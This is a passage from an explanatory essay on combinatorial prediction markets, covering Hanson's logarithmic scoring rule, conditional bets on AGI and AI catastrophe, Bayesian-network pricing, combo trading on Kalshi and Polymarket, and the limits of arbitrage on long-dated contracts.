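The average cost is lower. Hanson shows that if the sponsor's opening probabilities are right and traders eventually become certain of the outcome, the expected loss is b times the entropy of the opening probabilities. Entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Here the expected loss is $943. Two separate markets on AGI and catastrophe, with the same b and opening prices, would cost $1,018 on average, and a third on catastrophe given AGI would add $250. The joint market is cheaper because the sponsor doesn't pay twice for the same information,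 since a trader who establishes that the catastrophe has happened has also established that AGI arrived.

The saving doesn't come from making the market shallower, because each event is as deep as it would be in its own market with the same b. According to *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, buying x shares of an event priced at p costs b × ln(p × exp(x/b) + 1 − p), however many outcomes the market has. Ten YES/NO questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, and if all of them start at the same price, the maximum loss with b = 1,000 is $6,931, the same as for ten separate markets.

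### Three ways to raise the price of a catastrophe

Suppose a trader wants to raise the market's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The trader can bet on catastrophe given AGI, on catastrophe itself, or on AGI. With the logarithmic rule, the trader's profit in any outcome is b × ln(that outcome's new price/its old price). The table uses b = 1,000 and assumes the trader holds the position until the market settles.

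| Trade | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe | Profit if AGI and catastrophe | Profit if AGI only | Profit if neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Raise catastrophe given AGI to 30% | 50% | 30% | 15% | $405 | −$134 | $0 |
| Raise catastrophe to 15% | 52.8% | 28.4% | 15% | $405 | −$57 | −$57 |
| Raise AGI to 75% | 75% | 20% | 15% | $405 | $405 | −$693 |

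Raising the price of catastrophe directly takes about 463 YES shares, at a cost of about $57. The program raises the outcome "AGI and catastrophe" from 0.10 to 0.15 and shrinks the other two in proportion, from 0.40 to 0.378 and from 0.50 to 0.472. The price of AGI is now 0.15 + 0.378 = 0.528, although nobody has traded the AGI contract. The probability of catastrophe given AGI is 0.15/0.528, or 28.4%.

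The catastrophe price ends at 15% in all three cases. The other prices depend on which contract the trader chose and on the formula. Without the record of trades, someone who sees the AGI price rise from 50% to 52.8% can't tell whether a trader learned something about AGI or the program adjusted the price after a bet on catastrophe.

### Why a conditional bet leaves its condition alone

The bet on catastrophe given AGI doesn't change the price of AGI. Rearranging the profit formula gives an outcome's new price as its old price times exp(profit/b). If AGI never arrives, the market refunds the bet and the profit is zero. Since exp(0) = 1, every outcome without AGI keeps its old price. The total probability of "no AGI" therefore stays the same, and so does the probability of AGI.

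Hanson proves a stronger result in the 2007 paper on logarithmic rules. Suppose the market also covers a treaty on AI. A bet on catastrophe given AGI does not change the treaty's probability in any of three situations: AGI with a catastrophe, AGI without one, and no AGI. The bet can still change the treaty's overall probability, but only by making the first two situations more or less likely.

Hanson also proves that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged. The quadratic rule, another standard way of scoring probabilities, can change it. If a market using the quadratic rule started at the same prices, the conditional bet that raises the probability of catastrophe given AGI to 30% would also raise the probability of AGI from 50% to about 51.6%, even though the trader risked no money on whether AGI arrives.

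Hanson thinks that because people tend to know about a few events, they should be able to change those forecasts without disturbing the rest. His example is a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. The bettor takes no risk on Monday's weather, so the bet should not change the forecast for Monday. If Wednesday's weather was independent of Monday's in the market's forecasts once Tuesday's was known, the bet preserves that independence too. Hanson thinks such independence relations are worth preserving because people can often state them quickly and confidently, even when they find probabilities hard to estimate.

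The argument suits AI forecasts well, because a safety researcher may know a lot about how AI systems behave in tests but have no view on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. In *Coherent Futures*, a blog post proposing a joint market on the far future, Hanson imagines traders who specialise in the relation between nanotechnology and AI. Once they have set that relation, a change in the nanotechnology forecasts automatically changes the AI forecasts.

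However, a conditional bet can contain information about its condition. Someone who has seen a laboratory's secret research might bet on catastrophe given AGI because the system looks dangerous, and the same research might show that AGI is close. The program treats the bet as containing no information about when AGI will arrive. That seems a sensible default, since the trader can make a second bet on AGI's timing.

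### What a trader must believe

Each row of the table suits a different kind of news. If a safety method fails, catastrophe given AGI may become more likely while the chance of AGI stays the same, so the conditional bet is suitable. If a new training method brings AGI closer without making it more or less dangerous, the bet on AGI is suitable.

The direct bet on catastrophe is harder to interpret. It leaves the chance of AGI if no catastrophe happens at 0.40/0.90, or 44.4%. The automatic rise in AGI's price is right only if the trader's news also leaves that chance unchanged. This could be true if, for example, a forecaster with an excellent record gives catastrophe a 15% chance without explaining why. The trader then has no reason to change the relative odds of the two outcomes without a catastrophe, and the forecast is also some evidence that AGI will arrive, because this catastrophe requires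 AGI.

A trader who buys the catastrophe contract because a safety method failed also raises the price of AGI by mistake. Selling AGI until it returns to 50% would lower catastrophe from 15% to 14.2%. The trader can instead bet against AGI on the condition that no catastrophe happens, lowering that conditional probability from 44.4% to 41.2%. This returns AGI to 50%, keeps catastrophe at 15%, and raises catastrophe given AGI to 30%. Under the logarithmic rule, profits and losses depend only on the starting and final probabilities, so the trader ends with the same profits and losses as someone who had bet directly on catastrophe given AGI.

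Better software could prevent many such mistakes. *Combo Markets, Live!*, a blog post announcing Hanson's research market DAGGRE, describes an interface in which users assume one event happens and then edit the probability of another. A user who thought the use of chemical weapons in Syria would draw in foreign armies could assume the weapons were used and raise the probability that foreign armies would get involved. Rothschild and Pennock similarly want exchanges to translate plainly stated judgments into the right orders.

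Other traders can reverse an automatic change too, but may not earn much by doing so. Suppose someone buys the catastrophe contract and the AGI price rises to 52.8%. A trader who is sure AGI should be at 50% would make about $1.55 on average by restoring that price, and would lose $54 if AGI arrived. A trader who is sure catastrophe should still be at 10% would make about $11 on average by reversing the whole bet, and would lose $405 if the catastrophe happened. The side effects of a bet are often smaller than its main effect, so there is less reward for correcting them.

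### Errors in the links

A joint market relies on whoever specifies how the events are connected. The three-outcome list treats a catastrophe without AGI as impossible, which is correct if the contract covers only catastrophes caused by AGI. If the sponsor used the same list for catastrophes caused by any AI system, the list would omit those caused by weaker systems. Traders couldn't correct this by betting, because each new price is the old price times some factor, so a price of zero stays at zero. With separate markets, they could at least push the price of catastrophe above the price of AGI.

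Larger markets often need more assumptions. To keep the number of probabilities manageable, a program may use a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend directly on which others. In the earlier example, the probability of high unemployment in 2036 is 30% with AGI and 4% without, which makes 17% overall. If the network connects unemployment to catastrophe only through AGI, then when a trader raises unemployment to 34%, the program raises AGI from 50% to 57.8% and catastrophe from 10% to 11.6%. A trader who had an ordinary recession in mind would therefore raise the estimated risk from AI by accident.

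The trader could have avoided this with two conditional bets, raising the unemployment forecast to 60% with AGI and to 8% without it. The overall unemployment forecast would still be 34%, and neither of the other forecasts would move.

Traders can't correct an error in the network's structure nearly as easily as a wrong price. For example, mass unemployment might make governments less able to control AI, so that catastrophe is more likely given both AGI and high unemployment than given AGI alone. A trader who believes this would naturally bet that unemployment and catastrophe will both happen. But by the criterion in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, this bet doesn't fit the network, because it would create a direct link between two events that the network doesn't link directly. The program has to refuse the bet, approximate it or add the link.

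Hanson notes that in a small market, with about a dozen questions and a few possible answers to each, a program can store every combination of answers, so it doesn't have to assume that any questions are independent. Twelve YES/NO questions have only 4,096 combinations, and a dozen questions could cover the main forecasts about AGI and its consequences. The sponsor would still have to define the questions correctly and avoid ruling out outcomes that could happen.

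Larger markets need simplified networks to keep the computation manageable. Hanson would let traders change the links if they can afford the necessary bets and the network doesn't become too complex. But Hanson and colleagues point out that deleting a link can leave earlier bettors with positions they can't sell. Hanson also concedes in *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!* that the best forecasts don't fit the simple networks a computer can handle exactly. A reader replied that American election results are so closely related that traders who added links up to the limit could produce very strange models. AI forecasts may pose a similar problem, since so many of them depend on how quickly AI improves.

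### Mistakes that spread

Even with the right links, a joint market spreads the effects of bad bets as efficiently as those of good ones. A foolish bet on unemployment can immediately change the forecasts for AGI and catastrophe, whereas on separate markets it changes only the price of unemployment until someone trades another contract in response.

Mistakes can also spread between separate markets. If a bad bet makes prices violate the product rule, arbitrage can move the linked prices. But a bad bet on unemployment needn't create an arbitrage opportunity, because many levels of unemployment are compatible with the same chance of AGI. In that case, a joint market spreads the mistake further than arbitrage would.

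Hanson answers that anyone who knows better can profit by reversing the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment suggests that such corrections are unreliable in small markets. They raised some prices on Manifold and lowered others at random, and 60 days later more than half of the difference between the two groups remained. Those markets were separate, so the experiment doesn't show how a joint market would recover. But if it recovered equally slowly, every linked forecast would also stay slightly wrong.

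Automatic adjustment therefore makes most sense when informed traders supply most of the money or check the market often. On a rarely traded AGI question, one confident but mistaken trader could distort several linked forecasts for months.

### Who pays for coherence

Besides keeping prices consistent, the sponsor's money gives informed traders a reason to trade, because they can expect to profit at the sponsor's expense. Without a subsidy, Hanson argues, rational people who have already hedged their risks shouldn't want to bet against each other, since one trader's gain is another's loss. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post, therefore treats the subsidy parameter b as the price a sponsor offers for information, which should depend on how important the question is.

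Sponsors are hard to find because they pay for a forecast that everyone can read for free. Hanson writes in *Coherent Futures* that he had been looking for six years for someone to fund a joint market on the far future. A small market would not be expensive, since a sponsor of ten YES/NO questions with b = 1,000 would lose less than $7,000 at most. But anyone with about $223 could then move a forecast from 50% to 60%. Raising the cost of that move to $223,000 would require b = 1,000,000 and a maximum subsidy of about $6.9 million.

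A different formula can't remove this cost entirely. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* proves that any guaranteed minimum depth implies a minimum worst-case loss, at least within the class of market makers it studies. In *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) instead vary the depth over time. Their program blends several market makers of different depths and changes the weight on each as people trade. A fee keeps traders from making a riskless profit when the weights change, and the sponsor's loss stays bounded. In simulations, the market became deeper during sustained trading and shallower as the sponsor's possible losses grew.

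This flexibility has a drawback for linked forecasts. A blend of logarithmic rules with different values of b is not itself logarithmic, so by Hanson's theorem it can't guarantee that a conditional bet leaves the probability of its condition unchanged. A sponsor who wanted adjustable depth might have to accept that bets on the danger of AGI sometimes move the forecast of its arrival.

Rothschild and Pennock suggest a cheaper design that keeps the order book but has the exchange match offers across linked contracts. Suppose one trader offers 15 cents for "AGI and catastrophe", another offers 45 cents for "AGI without catastrophe", and a third offers 45 cents for "no AGI". Together they offer $1.05 for three contracts that will pay exactly $1 in total. The exchange can sell one contract to each trader and either keep the extra five cents or return it to them. It takes no risk and needs no sponsor.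 But if the offers add up to less than $1, the exchange can't sell the set without losing money, and someone with information about an obscure question may still find nobody to trade with.

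## Making joint markets computable, and their record in use

The number of combinations in a joint market doubles with each added yes-or-no question. Thirty questions have about a billion combinations, and 100 have more than 10^30, too many for any computer to store. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) puts the limit for programs that list every combination at about 20 related questions. Larger markets need shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut can affect which prices move after a trade.

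### Why exact prices are hard to compute

A fast way to calculate exact prices without the full list is unlikely to exist for Hanson's logarithmic rule. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* proves that the problem is #P-hard, even if traders may bet only on pairs of events, such as "A or B". This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Counting all the ways to complete a half-empty sudoku, for example, can take far longer than checking one completed grid.

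A small example shows how prices relate to counting. Suppose a market covers three events, A, B and C, and gives each of the eight combinations a weight of 1. Someone buys b × ln(8) shares of "A or B". Under the logarithmic rule, this multiplies by eight the weight of every combination in which the bet pays. Someone else then buys the same number of shares of "B or C".

| Combinations in which | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
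|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets pay | 5 | 64 | 320 |
| One bet pays | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Neither bet pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 8 | – | 337 |

The program's cost function now equals b × ln(337). Dividing 337 by 64 and rounding down gives 5, the number of combinations that satisfy both bets. With three events, you can count these by hand. With hundreds of events and bets, a fast pricing program would let you count the combinations quickly by the same method, and computer scientists doubt that any program can do that. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to a class of other market makers, so a different formula may not make pricing fast.

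The proof concerns the worst case in large markets. A joint market on a dozen AI questions has few enough combinations to list them all, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain why nobody runs one.

### Storing only the direct links

A Bayesian network, which records only the direct links between questions, needs far fewer numbers. In the earlier example, AGI was directly linked to high unemployment and to catastrophe, but those two were not directly linked to each other, so the program can store two small tables instead of one large one.

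| | High unemployment | No high unemployment | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 15% | 35% | 10% | 40% |
| No AGI | 2% | 48% | 0% | 50% |

When a trader raises the price of unemployment from 17% to 34%, the program doubles both numbers in the first column and shrinks those in the second so that the four still add to 100%. The AGI row now totals 57.8%. Since both tables include AGI, the program scales the AGI row of the second table to match, which raises the price of catastrophe to 11.6%. These are exactly the prices that a full list of combinations would give.

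Two tables save nothing with only three questions, but the saving grows quickly as questions are added. A market with 100 questions needs at most 3,200 numbers if no table covers more than five questions. Sun and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 960 questions. Speed depended heavily on the size of the largest table and little on the number of questions. The software easily handled tables of 11 questions (2,048 entries) but slowed noticeably as tables approached 21 questions (about two million entries).

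Sun and colleagues also keep a matching set of tables for each trader, which the program uses to calculate the most that trader could lose. With b = 1,000, for example, a newcomer with $4,605 could move a 65% forecast to anywhere between 0.65% and 99.65%. The program must reject any trade that would move the forecast outside that range, because the trader might be unable to pay.

The software locked the market briefly after each trade while it updated the tables. In a simulation with 37 questions, it rejected 4% of trades at eight trades per minute and 14% at 30 per minute. Contracts on AGI in 2035 are unlikely to trade that often, so the lock is a minor problem for them.

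Bets on two questions that share no table are harder to handle, because they don't fit the network unless the program adds a link. SciCast, a public forecasting market on science and technology, let its users add links. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that users had to stake a minimum amount to add a link, and that the minimum was higher for links that required more computation. This is a sensible way to ration computing time, but a link that needs little computation may get into the market before a more important one.

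SciCast followed DAGGRE, Hanson's market on foreign affairs, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for both. Hanson and colleagues report that DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid users, but not according to their performance. The plan for SciCast was about 1,000 questions and 3,000 unpaid users a month. Laskey and colleagues report that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000. SciCast is the closest precedent for a joint market on AI, and shows that one can run at a useful size.

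A market that can run at that size isn't necessarily accurate. Hanson wrote in 2008 that laboratory experiments had confirmed that joint markets were feasible and accurate. *An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* compared joint markets with simple ones and with individual forecasts. In one setting, three people forecast three variables, and in the other, six people forecast eight variables with 256 combinations. Experiments this small fairly test whether people can use the mechanism, but they are weak evidence about AI forecasts because the experimenters built the links themselves and knew the right answers.

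### A program that does the arbitrage

A design that takes less computation keeps the markets separate and has the exchange's own program correct inconsistencies between their prices. In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock let small logarithmic markets quote prices immediately, without checking any other market.

A separate process searches for broken rules, such as when a contract on Mitt Romney winning the first five Republican primaries, including Iowa, costs more than one on him winning Iowa. It then makes the trades an arbitrageur would make. The sponsor keeps the profit, which offsets some of the subsidy.

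Suppose AGI by 2030 trades at 60% and AGI by 2035 at 50%, each in its own market with b = 1,000. The program buys NO on the earlier deadline and YES on the later one until both prices reach 55.1%, for a profit of about $10. If the 2035 market had b = 100 instead, both prices would end at 59.1%. The program uses no information about AI, so how far each price moves depends on the markets' relative depth, as it would with an uninformed arbitrageur.

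The program also can't find every violation. Checking whether two complicated contracts could ever both pay is very hard in general, so the designers choose rules that are quick to check. Suppose market prices give each of three states an even chance of voting for either party, and each pair of states a 90% chance of voting differently. Each pair's price is consistent with the prices for its two states, so a program that checks only pairs would find nothing wrong. But with only two parties, at least two of the three states must vote the same way. A trader could buy "these two states vote the same way" on all three pairs for 30 cents in total and collect at least $1.

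The same design ran in public during the 2012 American election. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes WiseQ, a play-money game in which people could construct millions of predictions, including whether a chain of neighbouring states from Canada to Mexico would all vote for the same party. Between the market's opening on September 16 and its close on election day, 437 people made 3,137 trades, and over a third of these traders bet on at least one combination.

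WiseQ's forecasts for the presidential race in each state were more accurate most of the time than those of PredictWise, which combined polls, betting prices and a statistical model. Its Senate forecasts were slightly less accurate than PredictWise's. WiseQ's lead was larger for pairs of states, but PredictWise didn't publish forecasts for pairs, so Dudík and colleagues derived them using simple rules, such as treating the states as independent. WiseQ's designers had also set the opening prices, including the correlations between states, so some of the lead may reflect their assumptions rather than the traders' knowledge. The comparison also covers only one election, in which the state results were closely related.

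The conditional forecasts were probably more useful than the small gain in accuracy. On the morning after the first presidential debate, WiseQ gave Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency, and a 41% chance if he won Ohio. A joint market on AI could publish the chance of catastrophe given AGI in the same way.

### Moving to the nearest coherent prices

Kroer and colleagues add a step, called a projection, that can remove all the arbitrage, including violations that the simple rules miss. It replaces the current prices with the nearest coherent set, meaning one that obeys every rule. The distance to a coherent set is the profit that a trader who believed those prices would expect to make by moving the market to them. Moving a price by a given amount earns this trader more in a deep market than in a shallow one, so the projection changes prices in deep markets less.

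The result also depends on the number of contracts. In the deadline example, the projection gives 55.1%, as before, but this figure changes if the sponsor lists more deadlines, each in a separate market of the same depth.

| Contracts on AGI | Prices before | Price of every contract after |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 and by 2035 | 60% and 50% | 55.1% |
| By 2030, 2035 and 2040 | 60%, 50% and 50% | 53.4% |
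| By 2030 and by five later dates | 60% and five at 50% | 51.7% |

The more contracts there are at 50%, the further the 2030 price falls, although nobody has learned anything about AGI. The fall might be reasonable if traders set the later prices independently, because five prices would be better evidence than one. But if the sponsor opened them all at 50% and nobody traded them, the projection would count one guess five times. A sponsor could avoid this by running a single market on the year AGI arrives and calculating the price of every deadline from it.

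Corrections also work differently for unlikely events. Suppose an AI catastrophe by 2040 trades at 4% and one by 2050 trades at 1%, in equally deep markets. The projection halves the first price and doubles the second, moving both to 2.0% instead of their average, 2.5%.

Finding the nearest coherent prices looks as hard as listing every outcome, so Kroer and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs only a few outcomes at a time. It starts with a handful of outcomes and finds the mixture of them closest to the current prices. It then uses an integer-programming solver (software that searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices under stated rules) to find the outcome that would most improve the mixture. It adds that outcome and repeats until little improvement remains. If a new trade interrupts the calculation, the program uses its best result so far, provided that moving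 to it can't lose money.

They tested this on bets from Predictalot, a play-money game that Yahoo! ran for the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The tournament had 63 games and therefore 2^63 possible outcomes, or about nine billion billion. One of the solver's rules was that Duke and Cornell could not both win five or more games, because they would have met in the fifth round if both had won their first four.

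Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets through separate markets, markets with only the simpler rule-checking, and markets that also used the projection. They scored each design by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The table shows how much the projection improved this score over rule-checking alone.

| Part of the tournament | Median improvement on team and game results | Median improvement on the bets people made |
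|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| After the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first completed projection | 38% | 9% |

The improvement in the last row comes from late in the tournament, because the projection had a 30-minute time limit and first finished within it after 45 games were over. By then, 18 games remained, with 262,144 possible outcomes, few enough for a computer to list them all. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can make a market with 2^63 outcomes coherent. The remaining errors were also small by that point, so a modest improvement could look large as a percentage. Earlier in the tournament, the solver helped by working out which contracts the finished games had already decided.

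The replay also couldn't show how people would have reacted to different prices. Kroer and colleagues turned each bet into an order with a random maximum price, because they knew what each person had paid but not the most they would have paid. Even so, how much each trader could spend affected the accuracy of both coherent designs much less than that of the separate markets. They attribute this to links that let good information correct bad bets. This lower sensitivity would be valuable for AI questions, where a sponsor would have little basis for choosing the depth.

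### Combos on Kalshi and Polymarket

The closest thing to a joint market on the large exchanges is the combo, or parlay, which pays only if every event in it happens. Kalshi introduced combos in late September 2025. They made up 61% of its trading volume on the first full weekend of the 2026 American football season (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Polymarket opened them to all its users in August 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

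On both exchanges, a customer who wants a combo asks for a quote, and professional trading firms offer to take the other side. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) explain in *LOPMM* that federal rules bar the exchanges from taking one side of a trade. Neither exchange calculates combo prices from a joint distribution, and no program forces the quote to agree with the prices of the single contracts.

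If AGI trades at 50 cents and high unemployment at 17 cents, a coherent price for a combo of the two can be anywhere from zero to 17 cents. A price of 15 cents would imply a 30% chance of high unemployment given AGI, and 5 cents would imply 10%. The trading firm has to estimate how the events are linked, and it will probably add a margin for its risk. If it quoted 20 cents, a sensible customer would buy the unemployment contract alone. Buying the combo doesn't change the prices of the single contracts unless the firm hedges by trading them.

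Combos on AI contracts could still give forecasters rough conditional probabilities like these, but most combos trade too rarely to provide a steady price. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million trades in 5.76 million different combos on Kalshi during one week of September 2026, an average of about two trades per combo. Their data cover every category on the exchange but don't show how many of the combos involved AI.

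The volume figures also exaggerate how much money is behind these prices. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a record Saturday that month, long-shot combos made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion in volume, but customers staked only $4.1 million on them. This is probably because volume counts what contracts could pay out rather than what customers paid for them.

Researchers have begun to design automated market makers for combos. *ParlayMarket* (2026) proposes one approximate joint distribution for all combos, built from the individual events and the links between pairs. Moshrefi and colleagues' LOPMM instead gives each combo its own logarithmic market, but larger combos reuse information from the smaller ones they contain. For example, a new market on two events starts from the prices of the single events, which reduces the sponsor's losses. In a replay of Kalshi's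 combo trades on 83 basketball games, separate markets that didn't share information lost $174,050 on the combos, while LOPMM made $31.

However, LOPMM doesn't make the prices fully coherent, because information from a single contract reaches the combos but not the other single contracts. Suppose LOPMM starts with the earlier prices for AGI and unemployment, and a trader raises the price of AGI from 50% to 75%.

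| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, single contract | 50% | 75% |
| AGI and high unemployment | 15% | 22.5% |
| High unemployment without AGI | 2% | 1% |
| High unemployment, sum of the two combinations | 17% | 23.5% |
| High unemployment, single contract | 17% | 17% |

The combinations now imply a 23.5% chance of high unemployment, but the single contract stays at 17% until someone trades it. A full joint market would have raised that contract's price automatically. Moshrefi and colleagues acknowledge that traders might find sequences of trades that repeatedly take money from the sponsor, and say designers must prevent this before the system is used more widely.

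### Why full joint markets remain rare

Part of the explanation is legal. Hanson's design requires a program that takes the other side of every trade, and according to Moshrefi and colleagues, Kalshi and Polymarket are not allowed to do this themselves. DAGGRE was a research project and WiseQ used play money, so neither had to meet the requirements of a real-money exchange. In *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, Hanson expected the technology to be ready within a few years and left the legal problem for afterwards.

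Demand is also thin. WiseQ's users bought 514 different predictions, and 261 of these had only one buyer. An exchange that waited for someone to take the other side would probably have completed few of those trades. Kalshi's customers like combinations, but mostly as bets on sport. Trading firms can profit from those, although the business is risky (Covers, *How the Risky Business of Prediction Market Parlays Works*, 2026). A combination of AGI and unemployment in 2036 interests fewer people and would tie up the firm's money for a decade.

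Someone also has to specify the links between questions. WiseQ's program created 20,983 rules, nearly all of them automatically, because state and national results are related by simple arithmetic. The links in basketball brackets are equally clear, but those between AI questions rarely are, and Hanson admits he is far from having a satisfactory way for users to tell the program where links belong.

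An incorrect link can cost the sponsor money. A designer might set a rule that Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI can't cost more than its contract on any company announcing AGI, overlooking the OpenAI contract's looser terms. A human arbitrageur could make the same mistake once, but the program would repeat the trade every time the OpenAI contract's price rose above the other's.

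## Whether arbitrage works on distant and catastrophic outcomes

As long as AI contracts trade separately, their prices stay consistent with each other only if traders find it worthwhile to correct them. Many of the most important contracts won't settle for years, so even a guaranteed profit may be too small to justify the wait. Some also cover disasters after which nobody could spend the winnings.

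### The cost of waiting

A dollar that arrives in four years is worth about 85 cents today to someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A YES contract with a 70% chance of paying that dollar is therefore worth about 60 cents. The NO contract has a 30% chance of paying and is worth about 26 cents, so it is a good buy only when YES costs more than 74 cents. If YES costs between 60 and 74 cents, a trader who is certain that the chance is 70% has no reason to buy either contract. With a nine-year wait, that range is about 30 cents wide.

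Arbitrage has the same problem, because the trader is buying a guaranteed dollar that arrives later. In an earlier example, YES contracts on every possible answer to which company would first announce AGI by 2031 cost $0.90 in total, so the ten-cent profit is a return of 2.7% a year over four years. When the same contracts were overpriced, the trader paid $2.90 for four NO contracts that returned $3, or 0.9% a year. Arbitrage on the inverted AGI deadlines that Kalshi displayed in March 2026 would have earned about 1.5% a year over the two years to April 2028.

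One advantage of nested deadlines is that the first payout can come before the later deadline. A trader who buys YES on AGI by 2035 and NO on AGI by 2030 gets the first dollar by the end of 2030, provided the exchange pays YES as soon as AGI arrives.

The three-part trade on AGI, catastrophe, and catastrophe given AGI may take until the end of 2035 to pay its five-cent profit. Suppose the exchange requires a deposit covering the worst case on each contract. To sell the conditional contract for 20 cents, the trader then has to add 80 cents. Buying the other two contracts brings the total to $0.95, and the trader gets back $1 nine years later, a return of 0.6% a year. Even if the catastrophe contract were free, the return would be only 1.2% a year, so a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere would ignore the violation.

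An exchange could fix this by asking for no deposit and letting the trader keep the five cents immediately, because the three positions together leave the trader owing nothing in any outcome.

### What traders charge for delay

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) estimated the discount for delay on Polymarket. They treat a price as the probability of the event times a discount factor that shrinks as settlement gets further away. For months in 2025, for example, NO shares on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded at around 96 cents. The 4-cent gap presumably reflected the delay rather than a 4% chance of his return. A buyer at that price would have earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of the year.

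To separate the effect of delay on prices from the effect of doubt about the outcome, Gebele and Matthes selected contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, and looked at the highest prices for each length of time to settlement. These prices implied an average return of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest".

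They then used the discount to explain an apparent forecasting error. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more won more often than their prices implied, and the error grew with the time left before the contracts resolved. Adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, and worked about as well on events they had not used to estimate it.

Excluding the contracts that reversed removes cases where traders were right to be doubtful, so part of the measured discount may be compensation for risk. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt raises their estimates. Their longest category also covers everything more than 180 days from settlement, which is a weak basis for pricing contracts that settle in nine years. If their rates applied, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2035 would cost between 55 and 76 cents today.

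Their formula can't hold for both sides of a contract at once. YES and NO together cost about $1, so if the delay before payout lowers the price of NO, it raises the price of YES. Suppose traders know that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 is 1%, but want a return of 4% a year. They will pay at most 70 cents for NO, so YES could trade at 30 cents without any of them betting against it. Delay can therefore make a distant catastrophe look much more likely than traders think it is.

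A better test would start when the outcome is already known, because any remaining discount couldn't come from doubt about the event. *Price Discovery at the Boundary of Contractual Decidability* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a plan for such a study on Kalshi. The study will track the winning side's price from the moment public evidence decides the question, and will treat contracts that closed earlier separately. It started enrolling contracts in September 2026 and has no price results yet.

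### Interest on open positions

Exchanges can reduce the discount by paying interest. According to Gebele and Matthes, Kalshi pays interest on collateral and can change the rate. Polymarket long paid nothing on most locked money but later introduced a fixed 4% reward for holding certain long-dated contracts. If an exchange pays as much as traders could earn elsewhere, waiting costs them nothing, and even a one-cent violation is worth correcting. A trader would still have to check whether an AGI contract qualifies and whether the rate is likely to last until 2035.

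Near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and their prices vary less with time to settlement. This fits the explanation, but the exchanges also differ in their users, their fees and the topics they cover. Gebele and Matthes cite a simulated-market experiment by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which paying interest on open positions removed roughly 83% of the distortion in long-run prices.

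Interest doesn't help an arbitrageur who can't wait for settlement. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the classic account of this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Professional arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund buys a set of contracts for $0.95 that will certainly pay $1 in 2035, and a year later the same set sells for $0.85. The trade is now more attractive, but the fund shows a loss of more than 10%. If clients withdraw their money, the fund has to sell, which pushes the price further below $1. On an AGI contract, this could happen many times before settlement.

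### Money that is useless after a catastrophe

In the three-part trade, the contract on AGI by 2035 costs $0.50, the contract on a catastrophe caused by AGI costs $0.05, and the conditional contract costs $0.20. The trader buys the catastrophe contract only to cover the $1 they would owe if the catastrophe happened. Someone who expects to be dead by then, or to have no use for money, can leave that debt uncovered.

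This trader still sells the conditional contract for $0.20 and buys $0.10 of NO on AGI to cover the refund.

| Outcome | Profit with the catastrophe contract | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2035 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| AGI, no catastrophe | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| AGI and catastrophe | $0.05 | −$0.90, which nobody collects |

Skipping the purchase of the catastrophe contract doubles the profit in every outcome the trader survives. But the trader then pushes down the conditional price and, to a lesser extent, the AGI price, while nothing pushes up the catastrophe price. If the catastrophe contract was the mispriced one, these trades make the other two prices less accurate.

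The trade also stays profitable after the prices agree if it leaves out the catastrophe contract. Its profit is then the AGI price times the conditional price, which is positive as long as both prices are. Including the contract would bring the profit to zero once the prices satisfy the product rule. The same trader would also buy NO on the catastrophe itself, pushing down a price that may already be too low.

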